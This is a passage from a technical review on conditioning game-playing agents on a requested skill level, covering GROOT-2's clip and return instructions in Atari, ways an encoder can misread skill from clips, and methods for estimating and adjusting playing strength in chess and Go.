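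The full training loss is the sum of $L_{\text{dem}}$, averaged over the unlabelled recordings, and $L_{\text{lab}}$, averaged over the labelled ones. Training on the unlabelled recordings exposes the policy to a wide variety of play and trains it to act on codes from clips, while the labelled recordings determine which codes stand for which level. Both kinds of clip pass through the same encoder, so an unlabelled clip that resembles a labelled one should receive a similar code.

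Aligning clips with returns also trains the encoder to ignore differences in style that don't affect the score. A cautious player and a reckless one may both finish with a return of $+1$, and the second term pulls their clips towards the same distribution. Ignoring style suits a user who only wants to set a level, but a user who wants the agent to adopt the style of the clip would need labels that describe style. The second term also gives the encoder a wrong target when the label doesn't fit the clip, as with a clumsy passage from a high-scoring game.

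### One policy for a number or a clip

After training, the user can enter a normalised return such as $+1$ or supply a clip of someone playing at about that level. The encoder turns either instruction into a code in the same space, and the same policy acts on it. In four Atari games, the two kinds of instruction led to similar scores, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder maps them to the same codes.

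GROOT-2 uses a target return slightly differently from a Decision Transformer. It labels each clip with the return of its whole run and doesn't reduce that number as the agent scores, so the number describes how well to play throughout. An agent that has already reached the requested score therefore gets no signal to stop scoring, as with the generated policies of Di Ventura and colleagues.

Returns can also enter after the codes exist. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer*, first trained a policy on recordings of simulated robots without any rewards. Its code summarises the stretch of play that follows the current moment. A second network learns which codes are plausible in a given state. Once the agent starts to play and receives rewards, a third network learns to predict the return $R$ that follows each code, and Bayes'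 rule combines the two:

$$p(z \mid R, s) \;\propto\; p(z \mid s)\, p(R \mid z, s)$$

The agent samples a batch of codes from those plausible in the current state and uses the one with the highest predicted return. This agent performed as well as or better than a version that had rewards from the start, especially when the recorded play was poor. Xie and colleagues wanted high scores, but the formula holds for any return, so an agent could instead pick the code whose predicted return is closest to a target.

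In GROOT-2, returns shape the codes while the encoder is first learning what to store, whereas in the method of Xie and colleagues they do so only after a first stage of training has produced a set of codes. The return predictor can still modify those codes, but if the first stage left out the level of play, they would at first give the predictor little information about returns.

### Training without one of the losses

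Cai and colleagues tested how much each loss contributes in Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes eight plastic blocks around a board. Each instruction describes a result, such as moving the blue cube to the upper left corner. Users can give it as text or as a clip of the arm doing the task. An attempt succeeds if the arm finishes within 200 steps.

| Training | Instruction | Success rate |
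|---|---|---|
| Both losses | clip | 76% |
| Without the labelled loss | clip | 10% |
| Both losses | text | 82% |
| Without the unlabelled loss | text | 12% |

Without the labelled loss, the agent repeated the arm's movements from the clip and ignored the colours and shapes of the blocks, an experimental example of mechanical imitation. The original GROOT, which also lacks a labelled loss, scored 8% on the same tasks and made the same mistake.

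The second drop is harder to explain. Cai and colleagues report that the code for text instructions collapsed without the unlabelled loss. The labels can't be the problem, because LAVA, an earlier system that follows only text, reached 78% on this benchmark. The collapse must come from how GROOT-2 learns from the labelled loss alone. Cai and colleagues explain that the clip encoder then starts to store low-level actions because nothing restricts its code, but they don't explain why the text code should collapse.

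The experiment also removed the whole labelled loss, which both trains the policy on label codes and aligns the clip codes with them. The drop from 76% to 10% therefore doesn't show how much the alignment term contributes on its own. The size of the drop may also not carry over to levels of play, because the labels in the experiment were sentences. A sentence such as "put the red moon next to the blue moon" names the objects that matter, whereas a return is a single number for the whole game.

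In Minecraft, where the labels were also text, GROOT-2 followed hunting clips successfully 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GROOT. GROOT kept repeating the attack action, while GROOT-2 tracked the animals. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels less well, because GROOT-2 also has a different image network.

Labelling a modest share of the recordings brings most of the benefit. On Language Table, Cai and colleagues kept the number of recordings fixed and varied the share with text labels. Success with text instructions rose from 10% with no labels to 65% with a quarter of the recordings labelled and 82% with half. Raising the share to 80% added one point. The 10% success rate without labels is close to the 12% of the agent trained without the unlabelled loss, which supports the view that the collapsed text code had almost no influence on the arm's actions.

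Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found a similar effect in a related problem. Their codes are meant to capture a robot's action from two video frames, so here the codes should store the action. When they added moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes to videos of four simulated robots, the codes began to encode these distractions too. Using the true actions for 2.5% of the data while the codes were being learned made the resulting policies perform 4.2 times as well on average. The competing methods had the same action labels but used them differently, for example to translate finished codes into actions.

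They also advise against compressing codes too tightly for such videos. If a moving background explains more of the change between two frames than the robot's action does, a tightly compressed code may keep the background and drop the action. The KL term in GROOT-2 could fail in the same way, because it limits how much information the code contains, and only the labels indicate that the code should keep the level of play.

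## How well agents follow the level shown in a clip, and what they misread

Cai and colleagues compared clips and numbers as instructions in 35 Atari games, with one GROOT-2 network trained on all of them.

### Thirty-five games at three levels

The training data contained 350 million frames, 30% of them labelled with returns. After training, Cai and colleagues asked for normalised levels of −1, 0 and +1 in each game, expressing each level both as a number and as a clip. The clips were random 128-frame pieces of test recordings whose return was within 0.05 of the requested level. Atari agents usually see one screen in four, so each clip would cover about eight and a half seconds of play.

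The agent played 40 trials per instruction. In most games, its score rose with the requested level. Clips controlled the agent better than numbers in Pong, Seaquest, Skiing and Wizard of Wor, while numbers worked much better in Amidar, Battle Zone and Zaxxon. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A clip can show both the requested level and how to play at it, but in some games eight seconds may show very little about either.

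These results show that the agent usually gets the order of the levels right, but not how closely it matches each one, because Cai and colleagues present the scores as charts and report no return error. Three levels are also too few to show fine control. An agent that played weakly when asked for −1 and equally strongly when asked for 0 or +1 would still have scores that correlate with the requests at 0.87.

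The charts show interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This keeps a few extreme scores from distorting the average, but it means the charts don't show how often a single game goes badly wrong, which someone who wants an evenly matched opponent for one game would need to know.

The highest level tested may also fall well short of the best recorded play. The recordings come from three separate stretches of DQN's training: the first million steps, the steps between nine and ten million, and the last million. Cai and colleagues mixed these by number of steps but computed the mean and standard deviation over whole runs. Weak players often lose quickly, so they can contribute many runs in few steps. An invented example shows the effect:

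| Stretch of training | Steps in the mix | Length of a game | Number of games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 million | 500 steps | 4,000 | 10 |
| Middle | 5 million | 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 50 |
| Late | 3 million | 2,000 steps | 1,500 | 150 |

The mean is about 49 points and the standard deviation about 45, so a request for +1 standard deviation means about 94 points. The late games are at +2.2 standard deviations, far above anything in the test. Real scores vary within each stretch and differ from game to game, so the gap between the late games and the test may be smaller or larger.

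### Four games with and without return labels

In a smaller experiment, Cai and colleagues tested how much the return labels contribute. They trained two networks on Breakout, Demon Attack, Hero and Name This Game. One again had return labels for 30% of the data, and the other learned from the same recordings without labels. Both followed clips at levels −1, 0 and +1, with 20 samples per level.

Even without labels, the network could distinguish good play from bad to some extent. This is plausible because its code has to help predict the player's next actions, and good and bad players act differently. The labels improved the agent's response to clips, most in Hero and Name This Game.

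Cai and colleagues plotted the codes with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Each point was a clip, coloured by the return of its run. For the network without labels, the clips from Breakout, Demon Attack and Name This Game formed two groups, one of low returns and one of high returns. The researchers conclude that this network recognises only large differences in score. The Hero clips hardly separated, and this network was also hard to steer in that game. With labels, the codes changed gradually with the return in all four games.

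The Hero result is the most useful of these because the t-SNE map of the codes matches how the agent played. A map alone shows only that the codes contain information about the return. The policy might not use that information, and t-SNE can distort the distances between groups.

On a map of all four games, the labelled network's codes also followed one continuous pattern from low to high returns. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the games share a space of codes that helps knowledge transfer between them. But the network is trained to produce this pattern, since training aligns clips from every game with the same code for a given return. A stronger test of transfer would be to give the agent an expert's Breakout clip as its instruction for Demon Attack and see whether it plays well.

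### How much skill a video reveals

An agent can follow a clip's skill level only as well as the clip shows it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method for training an agent to outplay its examples. T-REX includes a network that rates gameplay videos, and the researchers studied how well that network can judge play from the screen.

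For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 complete games from different stages of a learning agent's training and ranked them by score. The network gives each observation $s$ a number $r(s)$. It adds these numbers up over a snippet of play and estimates the probability that snippet $j$ comes from a better game than snippet $i$:

$$P(j \text{ better than } i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}$$

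If the sums are 2 and 3, the second snippet has a 73% probability of being better. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the ranking. For most games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, and covered up the score and the number of lives.

In five games, including Breakout and Seaquest, the network's totals followed the true scores closely, even for play much better than any of the 12 examples. The agreement was weaker in Pong, Qbert and Hero. An agent trained to maximise the learned numbers scored nothing in Hero. The researchers attribute this partly to the game's greater complexity. GROOT-2 also depended most on labels in Hero, so skill there may be unusually hard to recognise on screen.

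People also make mistakes when judging skill from videos. Brown and colleagues showed online workers pairs of videos with a short description of the game's goal and asked which player did better. They collected six answers per pair, used the most common one, and dropped ties and pairs where most people weren't sure. The remaining judgements matched the true order between 63% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experienced players might do better, but a program that misjudges some clips isn't necessarily worse than a person.

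### Dull stretches of expert play

Each piece of a run is labelled with the return of the whole run, so a piece in which nothing happens gets an expert's label if an expert played the game. Brown and colleagues labelled their snippets in much the same way, using ranks instead of returns, and describe the labels as noisy. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on short snippets scored no points, so they had to switch to whole games with most of the frames left out.

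A simple case shows what GROOT-2 should do with a dull clip. Suppose its code is a single number, and the labels −1, 0 and +1 have codes centred on −1, 0 and 1. Of the Breakout clips that show only a rising ball, 20% come from runs at −1, 50% from runs at 0 and 30% from runs at +1. The training loss that aligns clips with labels is lowest when the clip's code is centred on the average:

$$0.2 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.1$$

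A clip with a difficult save might come from runs at level +1 in 90% of cases and from runs at level 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. If the agent acts on the centre of the distribution, as the original GROOT does, it plays strongly when shown the difficult save and at an average level when shown a dull clip, even though both clips may come from the same expert game.

Dull clips would therefore pull the agent towards the middle, so it would play too well for a clip at −1 and too badly for a clip at +1. This could partly explain why clips worked less well than numbers in Amidar, Battle Zone and Zaxxon. To test this, a researcher could cut one expert game into consecutive clips and have the agent play many games with each. The player and the return are the same for all the clips, so any consistent differences in the agent's scores must come from what each clip shows.

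The width of the code's distribution might also show when a clip is too ambiguous to use. In the example, the dull clip fits three levels, so its distribution should be wider than the difficult save's. A developer could reject clips whose distribution is too wide and ask the user for another.

### Lucky clips

Luck can make a weak player look strong in a clip, just as it can give a weak player's run a high return. In Breakout, a ball that slips through a gap in the wall can bounce around above it and break many bricks without touching the paddle. Good players open such gaps on purpose, but a beginner may open one by accident. If the clip shows only the bouncing, the agent may play like an expert, because experts usually produce that scene.

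To test for this misreading, a researcher could save a position in the emulator, let the same weak player continue from it many times with some randomness in its moves, and use the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring continuations as clips. The two clips would show the same skill with different luck, so an agent that recognises skill should play about equally well after both. If it plays much better after the lucky clip, it is responding to the points rather than the player's skill.

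### The stage of the game

A clip that starts late in a Breakout game shows a wall with many bricks missing. Weak players seldom get that far, so an encoder could learn to infer high skill from the missing bricks alone, without using how the player handles the ball.

How long a player survives is a strong sign of skill in many Atari games. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) tested an agent whose only reward was one point for each step it stayed alive. The agent reached moderate to good scores in several games, and in Pong it beat the paper's main method, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. It failed to learn Enduro and Seaquest, so rewarding survival alone doesn't work in every game.

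Pong also shows how the clue can mislead. The best of the 12 Pong games that Brown and colleagues used ended in a 6-point loss, and their network learned to rate long games without a clear winner higher. Among players who all lose, holding out longer is a sign of skill, but an expert who wins quickly would look worse by that standard.

GROOT-2's training may favour this shortcut. The KL penalty applies only to what the rest of the clip adds to the first frame. That frame already shows the missing bricks, but the player's reactions take many frames to see. This is an inference from the training loss, and only an experiment can show whether the trained network relies on the wall.

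Ordinary test clips can't settle this, because late positions come mostly from strong players. A researcher would have to separate the two, for instance by letting a weak player take over a strong player's late position and recording what follows. The four possible clips lead to different predictions:

| Clip | Agent that recognises skill | Agent that recognises the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player, opening | weak play | weak play |
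| Weak player, late position | weak play | strong play |
| Strong player, opening | strong play | weak play |
| Strong player, late position | strong play | strong play |

The two middle rows matter most to users. Someone who starts recording a strong player at the first serve would get an opponent that is too easy.

A method that works well for learning a reward can make this problem worse. When Brown and colleagues compared two snippets, they never let the one from the better game start earlier than the other. This improved their results, and they think one reason is that it encourages rewards that grow as the game progresses. A network that should judge skill at any stage instead needs pairs of snippets from the same stage.

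### The score on the screen

Many Atari games display the score, and late in a game that number is close to the final return. Cai and colleagues say they resized the images, first to 84 by 84 pixels in grey and then to 224 by 224, but they don't mention covering the score. The digits probably stayed in the clips, although the shrinking may have blurred them. It is unknown whether GROOT-2 uses them.

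*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks that had learned to predict the reward from Atari screens. The score display influenced the predictions most in Seaquest, while the ball had the most influence in Breakout. Removing the score from the screen made the Seaquest predictions quite noisy but did not change the Breakout predictions. The researchers recommend removing the display when testing reward-learning methods, because a network can otherwise predict the reward without learning much about the game.

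An agent can also depend on the displayed score while it plays. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed only the displayed score in Amidar, a maze game. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Every change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. One possible explanation is that the game is deterministic and the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route.

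If GROOT-2's encoder uses the score, a beginner's clip with a high number on the screen would produce strong play, and an expert's clip that starts at zero would produce weak or average play. A developer could test this by changing the digits in the clip and leaving the play as it is. The agent's own game should keep its normal score, since Atrey and colleagues showed that changing it can itself disrupt play. If the agent's results follow the edited number, the encoder is using the score. The developer could then retrain the network with the score covered and see how much control over the agent's level remains. In Breakout, the missing bricks would still be a clue, so the test with late and early positions would still be needed.

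*Saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, can suggest that the score matters to an agent, but changing the score is a much better test. Atrey and colleagues found that these maps looked much the same in Amidar whether or not the changed score harmed the agent's play. They also reviewed 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, and only three had further experimental support.

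### Recognising the player

GROOT-2's weak players are mostly early versions of DQN, so its encoder could learn to recognise the stage of training from habits such as aimless movements and use that as a proxy for skill.

This explanation could account for the two groups on the unlabelled network's maps just as well as a rough sense of skill could, because the recordings come from separate stretches of training with long gaps between them. The labelled network's gradual pattern is harder to explain this way, since three stretches alone would give it only three levels to distinguish.

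For DQN's own play, the stage of training is often a good stand-in for the score. In robot simulations, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings by when the learning agent had produced them rather than by score, and most of the resulting agents did about as well as those trained on the true ranking. Amidar may be an exception among the Atari games. Tatematsu and Wachi found that the share of runs from late in DQN's training peaks there at middling returns. The habits of a late network would then be a poor guide to the score, which might help explain why target scores worked better than clips in that game.

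To tell skill from habits, a researcher could choose clips with the same return from different stages of training. An agent that follows the return should play at the same level after each. Clips from people also matter, because a human beginner may move the paddle with a clear purpose and still miss the ball. An encoder that associates weak play with aimless movement could encode this beginner's clip as expert play. The GROOT-2 tests don't cover such clips, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a home recording.

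### A style or a task taken for a level

A clip always shows a style of play as well as a skill level. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, a clip might show someone who stays near the surface and shoots only at close targets. The user may want the agent to play as well as this person, to play as cautiously, or both.

Cai and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with the robot arm in Language Table. They suspect that the agent sometimes mistakes a clip of one task for another. A block that ends up beside another block might be there because the task was to bring them together, or because it had to be on that particular side. These are the success rates for three of the five kinds of task:

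| Task | Text, half the data labelled | Clip, half labelled | Text, all labelled | Clip, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate two blocks | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Push one block to another | 84% | 78% | 86% | 82% |
| Push one block to a given side of another | 74% | 64% | 76% | 62% |

Clips did almost as well as text when the task was easy to recognise, and they did worst when the side mattered. Labelling all the data didn't narrow the gap with text in those cases. The margins of error are several points wide, so the small changes between the two halves of the table mean little. But more labels alone don't seem to solve the problem, since some clips fit two descriptions however much the agent is trained.

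In Atari, the return labels train GROOT-2's encoder to ignore style, so the agent may match the cautious Seaquest player's score by taking risks. Without labels, it might copy the caution and score much more or much less than the player did. A test would need clips that vary style and return separately, with cautious and reckless players who get the same return, and cautious players who get different returns. The score alone can't show whether the agent copied the style, so the researcher would also measure style, for example by the share of time the agent spends near the surface.

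A similar ambiguity arises when an expert plays skilfully up to a low score and then lets every remaining ball drop. If the whole run has a return of −1, GROOT-2 labels both the skilful part and the dropped balls with that level. Shown a clip from the skilful part, the agent would probably play well, because most clips like it come from high-scoring runs. A user who wanted a final score of 40 points would do better to enter that number than to show a clip.

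## Estimating and reproducing playing strength in chess and Go

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so it produces no score that a user could set as a target. The result also depends on the opponent as much as on the player. A program that wins half its games may be playing beginners or grandmasters. Users therefore have to state the level as a rating or a rank.

### What a rating predicts

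The Elo system gives each player a number $R$ and predicts player A's average result against player B, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 1700 should score an average of $1/(1+10^{-0.5}) \approx 0.76$ per game against a player rated 1500, for instance by winning 60 games in 100 and drawing 32. The prediction depends only on the difference in ratings, so it is the same for players rated 2700 and 2500. After a game, a player's rating changes by an amount that depends on how much the result differs from the prediction. The average gap of 49 points between the chess agent ALLIE and its human opponents corresponds to an average score of about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a perfect match.

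As *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, this formula is a rescaled form of the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. That model gives each player a positive strength $\lambda$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

With $\lambda = 10^{R/400}$, this becomes the Elo formula. Researchers often write $\lambda = e^{\beta}$ instead and call $\beta$ the strength score.

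One rating per player can't describe every set of results. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no ratings fit. A milder problem arises when a rating comes from games against one opponent, because it partly measures how well a program plays against that particular opponent. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess model that follows style prompts, has an example. Based on games against the engine Stockfish set to 2000, one of the paper's models was rated 1890 and two rival programs were rated 2001 and 2021. At these ratings, the model should have scored about 35% and 32% against the rivals, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 64,746 games in the study raised the ratings of the paper's models by about 115 points and changed the programs' ranking.

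### Inferring strength from a few games

An Elo rating takes many games to settle because each result adds little information. The moves of a game contain more, and Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network to estimate strength from the moves alone. Their main experiments used Go, where amateur ranks run from 18 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. They sorted 495,000 games from an online server into 11 ranks, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan.

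The network gives a strength score $\beta$ to each pair of a position and the move that someone played there. No one knows the correct score for a single move, so the training uses only the order of the ranks:

1. Draw seven position-move pairs at random from each rank.
2. Score each pair, and average the seven scores to get $\bar\beta_i$ for rank $i$, where rank 1 is the strongest.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss

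$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{\bar\beta_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{\bar\beta_j}}$$

Each fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that rank $i$ wins against all the ranks below it. If three ranks have averages of 2, 1 and 0, the fractions are 0.67 and 0.73, and the loss is about 0.72. If the two weaker ranks swap averages, the second fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.72.

The averaging matters because strong and weak players often choose the same move. In the first moves of a Go game, the trained network gave every rank about the same score, presumably because weaker players memorise stronger players' openings.

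The estimator averages the scores of all the moves in a set of new games and picks the rank with the closest average. It was right more than 80% of the time with 15 games and 97.5% of the time with 100. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the rank from a position and a move, reached 49% with 100 games. If an error of one rank counts as correct, the estimator was right nearly 80% of the time after a single game. In chess, with eight ranks of 200 rating points each, it needed 26 games to pass 80% and reached 93.4% with 100.

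The estimator can also identify ranks it wasn't trained on. When Chen, Shih and Wu trained it only on the weakest and strongest Go ranks, it needed 38 games to exceed 80% accuracy on all 11 ranks. Some of its errors reflect the server's rules. New players can't start above 3 dan, so many 3 dan players are stronger than their rank suggests, and the estimator was less accurate than average on players at that rank.

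The follow-up, *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, adds networks that imitate human players of different ranks. For each of these networks, it computes how probable the player's actual moves were, as a geometric mean over the game. A small model then combines these probabilities with the strength score and with the size of the player's mistakes, as judged by a strong engine. The accuracies were:

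| Games | Go, strength score only | Go, combined | Chess, strength score only | Chess, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 37.5% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 56.3% | 64.8% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 79.6% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| 20 | 83.8% | 91.7% | 79.5% | 86.2% |

The imitation networks contributed much more than the measure of mistakes, which added little. A network that imitates 1-dan players is more useful than one that imitates 7-dan players for telling a 9-dan player from an 8-dan player. The 7-dan network rates the moves of both strong players as fairly likely, but the 9-dan player makes more moves that a 1-dan player would hardly ever find. Several networks together do much better than one. With 20 chess games, the probabilities from a network for 1500-rated players gave an accuracy of 13.8%, barely above the 12.5% of a random guess. A network for 1900-rated players gave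 33.0%, and the two together gave 65.1%.

All these figures come from games by many players of the same rank. With 15 games from one person, the accuracy of the combined method fell from 89.4% to 63.2% in Go and from 78.1% to 60.4% in chess. People have individual strengths and weaknesses, which average out over a group. A person may also be close to the edge of a rank. For example, an estimate 11 points too low moves a player rated 1610 from the 1600–1799 band to the one below. The estimate was still within one rank about 97% of the time, which is probably good enough to choose someone's first opponent.

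### Weakening the search

Most strong Go programs choose their moves with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). The program tries out continuations, returning more often to moves that have looked promising, and then plays the move it visited most.

An obvious way to weaken such a program is to allow it fewer visits. But Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, point out that its strength collapses below a certain number, and that it then falls into elementary traps that every human player learns to avoid. They leave the search alone and change only the final choice. If move $i$ has $N_i$ visits, the program plays it with probability

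$$p_i = \frac{N_i^{\,z}}{\sum_j N_j^{\,z}}$$

after removing every move with less than a tenth of the visits of the most popular one. A large $z$ nearly always selects the most visited move, and a negative $z$ favours the less visited ones. An invented example with four moves shows the effect:

| Visits | $z=2$ | $z=1$ | $z=0$ | $z=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78% | 59% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% | 33% | 25% |
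| 40 | 3% | 12% | 33% | 62.5% |
| 5 | removed | removed | removed | removed |

Without the removal step, a negative $z$ would mostly pick the last move, which the search may have visited only to rule it out.

Raising $z$ from −2 to 2 increased the rating of the Go program ELF OpenGo by about 830 points, almost linearly, with an error of about 48 points. That is a wide range for one setting, though Wu and colleagues estimate that human Go players span about 3,000 points, from beginners to top professionals. The method also works in a game without an opponent, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022).

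A program can find a suitable value of $z$ by playing, even though $z$ isn't a rank. Wu and colleagues lowered $z$ each time the program won and raised it each time it lost, in steps that shrank from about 100 rating points to 8. They tested this against copies of the program with fixed values of $z$ from −2 to 2. Depending on the opponent, the program won between 5.6% and 87.6% of its games with $z$ fixed at 0, and between 43% and 55% with the adjustment.

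AlphaDDA adjusts within a single game. In the first of the three versions that Fujita (2021), in *AlphaDDA*, describes, the program estimates its prospects $v$, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and averages the last few estimates. In Connect Four, it then searches

$$N = \big\lceil 10^{-2(v - 1.4)} \big\rceil$$

continuations, up to a limit of 200. In an even position it uses all 200, at $v = 0.5$ it uses 64, and when it is certain of winning it uses only 7. This version won 46% and lost 54% of its Connect Four games against a plain search with 100 continuations, and it drew 96% against the full-strength program. Against a player that moved at random, however, it won 98%, because even with a single continuation its network plays far better than that.

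Another version looks for moves that keep the estimated prospects balanced. It played about evenly with the random player, but the full-strength program beat it in 72% of their Connect Four games, and every other opponent beat it in at least 95%. Fujita explains that it avoids winning positions early on and then can't recover in the endgame.

### Searching for moves of a given rank

A user of the $z$ method has to find the right value for a rank by trial. Chen, Shih and Wu instead use their strength estimator to aim at a rank directly. At every step of the search, their program explores the move with the highest value of

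$$Q(s,a) + c\,\big(P(s,a) - c_1\hat\delta(s,a)\big)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the estimated chance of winning after the move, $P$ is how likely the policy network considers it, and $N$ counts visits. The new part is $\hat\delta$, the distance between the strength score of the move and its continuations and the average score of the target rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A move that is too strong for the rank gets less attention, and so does one that is too weak.

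The search explores many moves that no human would play, and an estimator trained only on human games gives these moves unreliable scores. In Go, a program guided by this estimator won at most 6% of its games against the 5-dan baseline at any rank setting. The researchers therefore trained a second estimator with an extra lowest rank made up of random legal moves. With this estimator, the win rate against the same baseline fell from 74% at the 9-dan setting to 4% at the 3–5 kyu setting.

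The levels come out in the right order, but their spacing is another matter. In chess, the baseline was the program set to 1600–1799, and the Elo formula converts its opponents' win rates into rating differences:

| Setting | Labelled difference | Predicted result | Actual result | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400–2599 | +800 | 99% | 84.8% | about +300 |
| 1800–1999 | +200 | 76% | 63.6% | about +100 |
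| 1400–1599 | −200 | 24% | 38.4% | about −80 |
| 1000–1199 | −600 | 3% | 17.2% | about −270 |

The labels span 1,400 points, but the play spans about 570. The search formula may partly explain this gap. The strength term shrinks as a move receives more visits, while $Q$, which always favours winning, does not. This would make the weak settings too strong. A learner who moved up one level would still face a stronger opponent, but the increase in strength would be smaller than the labels suggest.

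### Matching results and matching moves

Weakened chess engines don't play like weaker people, and Chen, Shih and Wu looked for the same mismatch in Go. They chose a value of $z$ for each rank so that the $z$ method and the estimator-guided search were about equally strong, and then counted how often each program chose the same move as human players of that rank:

| Program | Adjusts its strength | Human moves matched in Go |
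|---|---|---|
| Plain search | no | 50.4% |
| $z$ method | yes | 42.6% |
| Guided search, human games only | not successfully | 52.9% |
| Guided search, with random moves added | yes | 51.3% |

The $z$ method reaches the right win rate by choosing at random among the search's candidates, so its mistakes are unlike those of people. The guided search trained only on human games matched the most moves but lost nearly every game, apparently because a few terrible moves can lose a game without much changing the percentage of moves matched.

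Move matching also distinguishes poorly between skill levels. In chess, the plain search matched 41.9% of the moves of players rated 1000–1199, and the search aimed at their rank matched 43.1%, although the two programs differ greatly in strength. Many chess moves are obvious to everyone, and players of different levels differ mainly in the rest. An agent with the right win rate is enough for someone who wants an even game, but someone who wants to practise exploiting the mistakes of 1100-rated players needs an agent that also matches their moves. A test for that use should also compare how often the agent and those players make each kind of mistake.

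### Networks that take a rank as input

A network trained on ranked human games can take a rank as an input that specifies how strongly to play, much as a Decision Transformer takes a target return. The rank describes the player before the game starts, so the agent keeps it fixed during play rather than subtracting rewards from it.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes how ALLIE receives a rating. A separate input for each rating from 500 to 3000 would leave too few games for each one, and the network wouldn't know that 1500 is close to 1505. ALLIE instead learns one vector for 500 and one for 3000 and mixes them:

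$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000 - k}{2500}$$

For a rating of 1500, $\gamma$ is 0.6. The network takes the vectors for both players, followed by the list of moves, and predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) explains that each category has its own learned vector, which changes how the network's attention layers process the board. Maia-2 can't distinguish between 2100 and 2600, because both fall in the top category. Its successor Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), mixes two vectors as ALLIE does, but its scale runs from 0 to an engine-like 5000. A rating of 4000 is therefore a valid input, although no human has ever played at that level. KataGo's human-play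 model for Go takes both players' ranks and the date of the match as inputs, since openings changed after AlphaZero.

These networks output a probability for every move, and how the agent picks from them also affects its playing strength. Suppose 40% of players at some rank find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six mistakes, so each mistake has a probability of 10%. An agent that always plays the most likely move gets this position right every time, so it plays better than the people it learned from. An agent that draws moves according to their probabilities gets it right 40% of the time, as they do. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* mentions earlier work in which a network trained on human games played better than the humans in those games when it strongly favoured its most likely moves.

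### Whether the label matches the play

The most direct evidence on whether such a network plays at the requested level comes from ALLIE's 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess, in which the researchers set it to each opponent's rating. The version that came within 49 points of its opponents' level on average also used a search, which tried more continuations in positions where a person would think longer. It came much closer than the version that used only the network and the rating, so entering a rating was not enough by itself. It also came closer than a version that did the same average amount of search but divided it evenly among all moves. The 49-point gap is an average, so the agent may have been further off against particular people, and the result may not carry over to slow games.

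The labels on ordinary engines are less dependable. Stockfish has 21 skill levels, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that the engine searches to the same depth at every level but chooses a worse move more often at lower ones. The levels are unevenly spaced. The paper estimates ratings of 1320 for level 0, 1468 for level 1 and 2204 for level 5, which leaves about 1,000 points for the 15 levels above that. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) measured level 5 on a laptop, against two engines with published ratings, and got 1658 with a margin of 126, more than 500 points below the other estimate. Both papers warn that such figures depend on hardware, time limits and the pool of opponents.

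Stockfish also lets the user set a target rating. The second paper found that raising the setting from 2400 to 2600 added only about 100 points of actual strength, and raising it from 1800 to 2200 added about 300. The same kind of compression appeared in the estimator-guided chess program. When researchers use an engine as a reference, any error in its labelled rating carries over to the rating of every program that plays against it. A sound test of a rank-conditioned agent would use many human opponents of the requested rank, playing at the game speed the rating applies to, and would fit one set of ratings to all the games.

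### How a chess model represents skill

A network may learn about players' skill without seeing their ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models only to predict the next character in plain-text records of 16 million human chess games, without ratings. Estimating the players' skill should help a model predict their moves, since strong and weak players choose different ones.

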